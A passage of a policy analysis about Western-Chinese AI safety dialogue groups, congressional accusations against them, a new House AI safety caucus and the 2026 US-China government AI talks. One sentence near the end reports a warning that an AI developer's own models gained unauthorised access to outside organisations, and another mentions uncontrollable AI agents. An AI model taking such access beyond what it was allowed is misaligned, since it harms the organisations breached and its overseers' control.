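The fourth request is for work that dialogue groups already do. Twenty-nine members of Congress publicly backed it three months after Senator Cotton asked the Justice Department for an investigation, in a request that mentioned the Capitol panel. At least among Democrats, the accusations had not made talks between researchers too politically risky to support.

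There is no public evidence that a dialogue group suggested the letter or helped to write it. Two of the letter's other requests resemble IDAIS statements on red lines and non-state actors. If the groups claimed some credit on that basis, they would be relying on a similarity between two texts, which is the sort of evidence their accusers use.

House members announced a more bipartisan body on 19 November, an informal group of lawmakers called the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). The three co-chairs are George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. They plan to bring independent experts together with developers and officials to brief Congress after AI security incidents.

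Whitesides and Beyer had signed the September letter, so dialogue groups probably have sympathetic contacts at the head of the caucus. But the founders presented the caucus as a response to security risks at home, not as a way to improve relations with China, so Moran and the other Republicans could join without endorsing talks with Beijing.

Republicans made up about a quarter of the caucus's founders, but none signed the letter on China. This fits the idea that the China connection makes AI safety harder for Republicans to support, though it doesn't show that the accusations caused this. The letter came from Democratic leaders on a House committee, who may not have asked any Republicans to sign, and Republican distrust of Beijing is much older than the dispute over AI safety groups.

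### Work with China continued

The best-known organisations did not visibly abandon their contacts with China. The Institute for Security and Technology still went to Shanghai and Beijing in 2026, and Concordia's delegation visited Washington in October. Some people in Washington were therefore still willing to meet a Chinese partner, although it is unclear whether any were officials.

Concordia's research also kept its American readers. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column published in September, used Concordia's annual report to describe both progress and failures in China. For example, only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any model they released over the past year. The column used Concordia's figures to criticise Chinese companies, although Alex Colville had feared that Concordia would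 distract foreigners from such failures.

Thorbecke counted a dozen unofficial discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023, and argued that many more were needed. She wanted each side to understand enough about the other's fears, and what the other was doing about them, that neither would speed up recklessly out of suspicion. She did not think the two sides had to trust each other. Her column shows that a mainstream writer could recommend this work in public after a summer of accusations, though one columnist's support is not access to government.

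The accusations may have harmed some groups by making them more cautious in ways that only the groups themselves could document. An organiser might have moved a meeting with a Chinese professor from Washington to London, or dropped the idea before sending an invitation. Staff might have avoided criticising export controls for fear of a letter from Congress.

### The administration's own talks with Beijing

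About two weeks after Bessent criticised Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists, he was promoting AI talks with China himself, Semafor reported. He told CNBC during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement the following week, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

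Bessent called the planned talks one of the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment, according to AI Safety in China. He expected them to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks in the United States, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

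During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington the same week, the two governments announced a more formal arrangement. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, called it a dialogue on AI and said the "next round" would be in November (*Urgent*, 2026). The American side described the November talks as the first, while Beijing seems to have counted the exchange during the trade talks as an earlier round. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

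Bessent suggested later sessions might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* also reports that China's foreign ministry welcomed the new framework but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI worldwide.

Before Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint reports that the dialogue's aims included sharing good practice in testing advanced models and preventing misunderstandings. After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the summit included this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military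 SI*. It is unverified whether the dialogue held its own session in November or whether the incident channel is working.

Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence during his visit to Shenzhen. His administration is willing to exchange warnings and testing methods with Beijing, but it shows no interest in the international body with common minimum rules that the IDAIS scientists recommended in Venice.

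### What official talks mean for unofficial groups

The official dialogue makes it harder to argue that talking to Chinese experts about AI is disloyal in itself, because the president's own officials are doing it. But it does not give dialogue groups a role in the talks. Xinhua and Yeni Şafak describe the September agreement as covering an exchange of views between governments and a channel for incidents. Neither outlet mentions the talks between researchers that the House Democrats had requested a week earlier.

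The first exchange took place within trade talks, which was not ideal for scientists either. Officials who are also bargaining over tariffs may be tempted to treat safety promises as something to trade. Thorbecke warned against this two weeks before the commerce ministry's announcement. In May, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, suggested that the governments discuss American chip exports in separate meetings to create a better atmosphere. A short exchange may also leave little time for the technical details of testing a model.

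It is hard to tell whether the unofficial groups influenced the agenda. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, whose colleague Xue spoke on the Capitol panel, recommended ways for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. The House Democrats asked for a similar channel in September, and the presidents agreed to one a week later. But the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline during the Cold War, so officials could have thought of the idea without a dialogue group.

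Official talks could eventually reduce the demand for unofficial ones, if diplomats decide they no longer need scientists to carry messages. They could also increase it, because an official who has to discuss uncontrollable AI agents with a Chinese counterpart might first want to know what specialists on both sides consider possible. If a dialogue group lost influence because governments had taken over part of its work, that would be a sort of success for the group, and the accusations would not have caused the loss.

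### Why did access hold up?

The summer's security incidents probably did the most to widen access to Congress. They were the reason for Sanders's briefing, and the founders of the House caucus cited the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's warning that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. The House Democrats cited recent warnings from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. In September Semafor reported growing agreement behind the scenes on a bipartisan Senate AI bill. Lawmakers could do all of this without deciding whether the critics of dialogue groups were right.

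The incidents also make any harm from the accusations harder to measure. Suppose an AI safety group lost three of its ten regular contacts in Congress in June because of the accusations, then gained six after the July breach. Comparing April with September would show only an increase from ten contacts to 13, and not the three lost because of the accusations.

The weeks between the Capitol panel and the breach are therefore more revealing than the autumn. They include Sam Lyman's first report and the letters from Cotton and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A meeting cancelled in those weeks would be much stronger evidence that the accusations hurt the groups than anything in September is that they did not. No group has publicly reported such a cancellation, but a group hoping to repair the relationship would have good reason to keep quiet.

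Trump's diplomacy explains less, because it made it somewhat easier politically for Republicans to discuss AI with Chinese officials but did not stop the accusations. Lyman published his report three days after Trump left Beijing, and Cotton wrote to the Justice Department the following month. Both men could support official talks and still object to foreign influence on the American debate. Lyman more or less did so when he conceded that the two governments might one day have to negotiate.

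Party politics may matter more from now on. The Democrats won control of the Senate in the midterm elections, so Cotton will presumably lose the chair of its Intelligence Committee in January. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) report in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Judging by the September letter, the new majority will probably be more open to AI diplomacy with China, but not all its members will be friendly. Mark Warner, one of its senior members, attacked Sanders's data-centre bill because he thought it would help China.

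Hickok and Rotenberg want the new Senate to discuss AI in public. They criticise the nine private forums that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised in 2023, where technology executives had privileged access and outsiders could not check what they said. Sanders's September briefing was private too, although he chose researchers instead of executives. The published witness lists from public hearings would show whether senators of both parties are still willing to hear from people who work with Chinese scientists.
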